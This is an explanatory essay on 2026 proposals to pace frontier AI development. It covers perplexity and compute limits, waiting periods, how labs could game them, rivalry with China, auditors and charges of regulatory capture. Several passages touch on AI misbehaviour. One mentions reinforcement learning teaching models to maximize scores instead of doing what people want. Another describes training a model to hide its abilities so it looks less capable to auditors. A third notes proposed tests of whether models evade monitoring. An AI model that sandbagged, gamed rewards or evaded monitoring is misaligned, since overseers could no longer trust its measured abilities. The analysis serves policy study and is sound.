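Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. After pretraining, laboratories use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as coding. This training can make a model much more capable while barely changing its pretraining loss.

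His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, in figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If laboratories had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, this training can teach models to maximize their scores instead of doing what people want.

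Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but his figures are convincing evidence against a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had already conceded the basic point. Pachocki had proposed using perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan also wants a combination. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan would measure capability after all training is complete, test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the laboratories would check the results.

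In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project see the gap Kaplan describes as a reason to add other limits to the one on perplexity, not to reject it. But they also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity limit would come too late to prevent what Pachocki fears most.

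### Which limits are easiest to game

A laboratory could stay within a perplexity limit by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite.

Some tricks would be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and its makers train it to give the correct token a probability of one in a million once every 200 tokens. Its loss would rise to about 0.76, and it would seem no more advanced than the OpenAI model that started producing new mathematics. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities the company had hidden.

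A simpler problem with **compute caps** is that better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that started at 10²⁶ would not cover them. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

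Larsen and Dean avoid this problem by capping the share of compute used for capabilities research, whatever the size of each training run. But a company could label that research as safety work. On the plan's website, they propose a boundary between the two and estimate that thorough auditing could keep errors to about 6% (Dean and Larsen, 2026).

Checking a *waiting period* would take more than counting days, because people would dispute when a model was finished, whether it was "much more capable" than the last one, and which research counted as exempt safety work. A laboratory could also break the rule on computers that nobody monitors. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period requires companies to report how they use their compute and outside auditors to verify the reports.

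Rules that require a completed review, such as the two clocks, are probably the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a laboratory can define the review narrowly or hire a friendly reviewer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety document for California law and another that it actually follows.

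But of these triggers, only a review depends directly on what people have learned. Ninety days can pass without anyone studying the model, and a company can meet a compute cap without understanding it. A sensible compromise would be a fixed minimum wait, extended if necessary until an independent reviewer has answered a published list of questions. Amodei's plan could work this way if the agency extended the wait whenever important questions remained open.

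Progress can also build up behind any limit. If companies keep discovering better algorithms but can't use them, ending the limit may release several generations of improvement at once. Larsen and colleagues call this an *overhang*, and think the time gained is usually worth this risk. An overhang is a particular concern for intelligibility because reviewers who had kept up with small changes would suddenly face a very large one. Lifting the limit in small steps would help.

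### Rivals who may not slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why laboratories that want to slow down may keep racing. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer to slow down together. Each can win customers by continuing if it expects the other to slow down, and would lose customers by slowing down alone if it expects the other to continue. So both continue.

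Some laboratories have slowed down on their own. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, although this put it at a real disadvantage to its rivals and it did not know whether they had comparable standards. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

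Anthropic will also make up some of the time lost to its delay because its smaller experiments are continuing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A law that bound every American laboratory would remove much of the competitive pressure between them. The government can already delay a release. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns. Those interventions restricted access to finished products, which officials can easily observe. But a waiting period would govern how a company uses a model internally, so enforcing it would require inspectors.

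Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he says some kinds of coordination between rivals are legally difficult and would need government support.

### China and open-weight models

China is the harder problem, because many Americans assume that if their laboratories slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that learning from American models and methods roughly halves China's lag, from 13 to 14 months to six to seven. If American laboratories delayed each release by another six months, Chinese ones would also have to wait longer to learn from it.

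This argument is strongest for delayed releases. ChinaTalk expects limits on American research itself to shrink the US lead over China, though probably not eliminate it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that such limits would leave China with less advanced models and algorithms to copy or steal. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a modest American slowdown would be less reckless than it first appears.

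They may not persuade anyone. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If every lead seems too small, politicians will always postpone the slowdown until the country is further ahead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

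Open-weight models make any delay harder to enforce. Their developers publish the weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run the model and nobody can recall it. A government could require a developer to finish a review before publishing the weights, but it couldn't stop people abroad from using a model that was already public. American regulators could still forbid American laboratories from using such a model for research during a waiting period, but enforcing that would also require inspecting the laboratories' computers.

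### Auditors, accords and a proposed compact

The closest thing the United States has to enforcement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies in the Accord agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have common standards to check against. Neither deadline limits the pace of AI, but auditors with access to computing records could later verify compliance with a waiting period or a compute cap, which would otherwise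 depend on the companies' own reports.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced in November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

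That list contains no pace limit either. G20 agreements generally aren't binding, and a text that the United States and China can both sign will probably be vague. Disclosing incidents may be its most useful part, because a warning from one country could help another recognise the same fault, and governments could share warnings without agreeing on how fast anyone should develop AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

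David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to serve themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei published the plan 11 days after Anthropic's record stock market debut, and a leading company benefits from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Regulators would also depend on the leading laboratories for expertise, and the laboratories could steer them towards measures that suit their own methods.

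Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video AI company, who argues that only the largest laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop an AI project.

Amodei's plan addresses some of this. It would apply only to companies at the frontier, let states pass stricter laws, and leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Some of the proposed limits would also hurt the leaders most. A capability threshold stops the most advanced laboratory first, while its rivals can keep catching up. McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors. But audits and risk reports have fixed costs, which are a greater burden for a newcomer just reaching the frontier.

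Le Pogam's point about officials needs a better answer, since they could use a power to block training for political or commercial ends. A rule with published thresholds, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would leave less room for abuse than a general power to stop "unacceptable" risks.

Sacks's alternative, discussed in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, is to rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a faulty product sue its maker. Amodei wants to keep liability but does not think it is enough alone. Lawsuits come after the harm, and they work best when victims can identify what hurt them, which is hard when an AI system is opaque.

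### The cost of waiting

A slowdown would also delay any benefits from the next models. Amodei understands this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the next generation of AI would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 1,150 more deaths. Repeated delays would add to that number, and nobody could identify exactly which people would have lived.

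In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments could do it badly. They favor preparing now but intervening only if automated research crosses a dangerous threshold. They say any measure should, among other things, target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI.

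One economic model suggests that slowing capability research may add little protection if laboratories expand safety research early. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models laboratories shifting compute from customers to safety research without cutting capability research. Doing this early lowered the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%, and from an assumed 25% to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

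The starting probabilities and the effect of safety research are assumptions, so the model doesn't show how dangerous AI is. It does show that, under some conditions, extra safety work can achieve nearly as much without a slowdown. Supporters of pacing have to explain what people would learn with more time that they could not learn with more compute. Some effects take time to appear, but the proposals would be stronger if they listed the questions people should answer during each delay.

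Rodriguez (2026) replies in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that slowing development would take nothing away from people who already use AI. If companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could keep using ChatGPT as they do today, and researchers could keep finding uses for existing models in medicine and science. This is a good answer for treatments that today's models can help discover, but not for any that need a better model.

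Some people consider all these proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would avoid arguments about how long to wait, but it would still require a way to measure when AI is too powerful, and it would face competition from the same rivals.

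### Systems already in use

Rodriguez's reply reassures people who worry about losing useful tools, but it also supports another criticism, that pacing development leaves existing systems ungoverned. If people could use ChatGPT exactly as before, employers could still use it to screen job applicants without telling them why they failed. Australia's Robodebt scheme needed only income averaging, which no limit on advanced AI would have restricted.

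A slowdown could increase the number of automated decisions. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of a company's compute spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51% as capabilities research shrinks. Customers would get more than two and a half times as much computing power, and some would use it to make more decisions about people. Unless they also hired more reviewers, they would fall further behind on checking those decisions, even though new models were arriving more slowly.

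Supporters of pace limits can fairly answer that a law about building AI need not also regulate employers and welfare offices. Other laws do that, and they might work better if AI systems changed less often. But a waiting period doesn't create or fund the courts, regulators and appeal procedures that this benefit depends on.

### Limits that one city can enforce

Slowing decisions within one agency or company avoids most of these difficulties. Seattle can check whether a platform gave a courier 14 days' notice by comparing two dates, without measuring the model's intelligence. The courier knows both dates, so she can report a breach without an auditor or any knowledge of the software.

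Competition is also easier to manage. Every platform that delivers meals in Seattle has to follow the city's rules, wherever its programmers work. A benefits agency has no rivals, so the government that runs it can cap its daily notices or suspend a decision during an appeal even if China doesn't do the same.

Enforcement can still fail. Uber's drivers waited about six years for a fine under European law, although discovering what had happened did not require a new measure of AI progress. Seattle lets platforms close an account immediately for egregious misconduct, so a platform could also avoid the city's notice period by accusing more couriers of it. The city could detect this by counting how often each platform uses the exception and checking a sample of the evidence.
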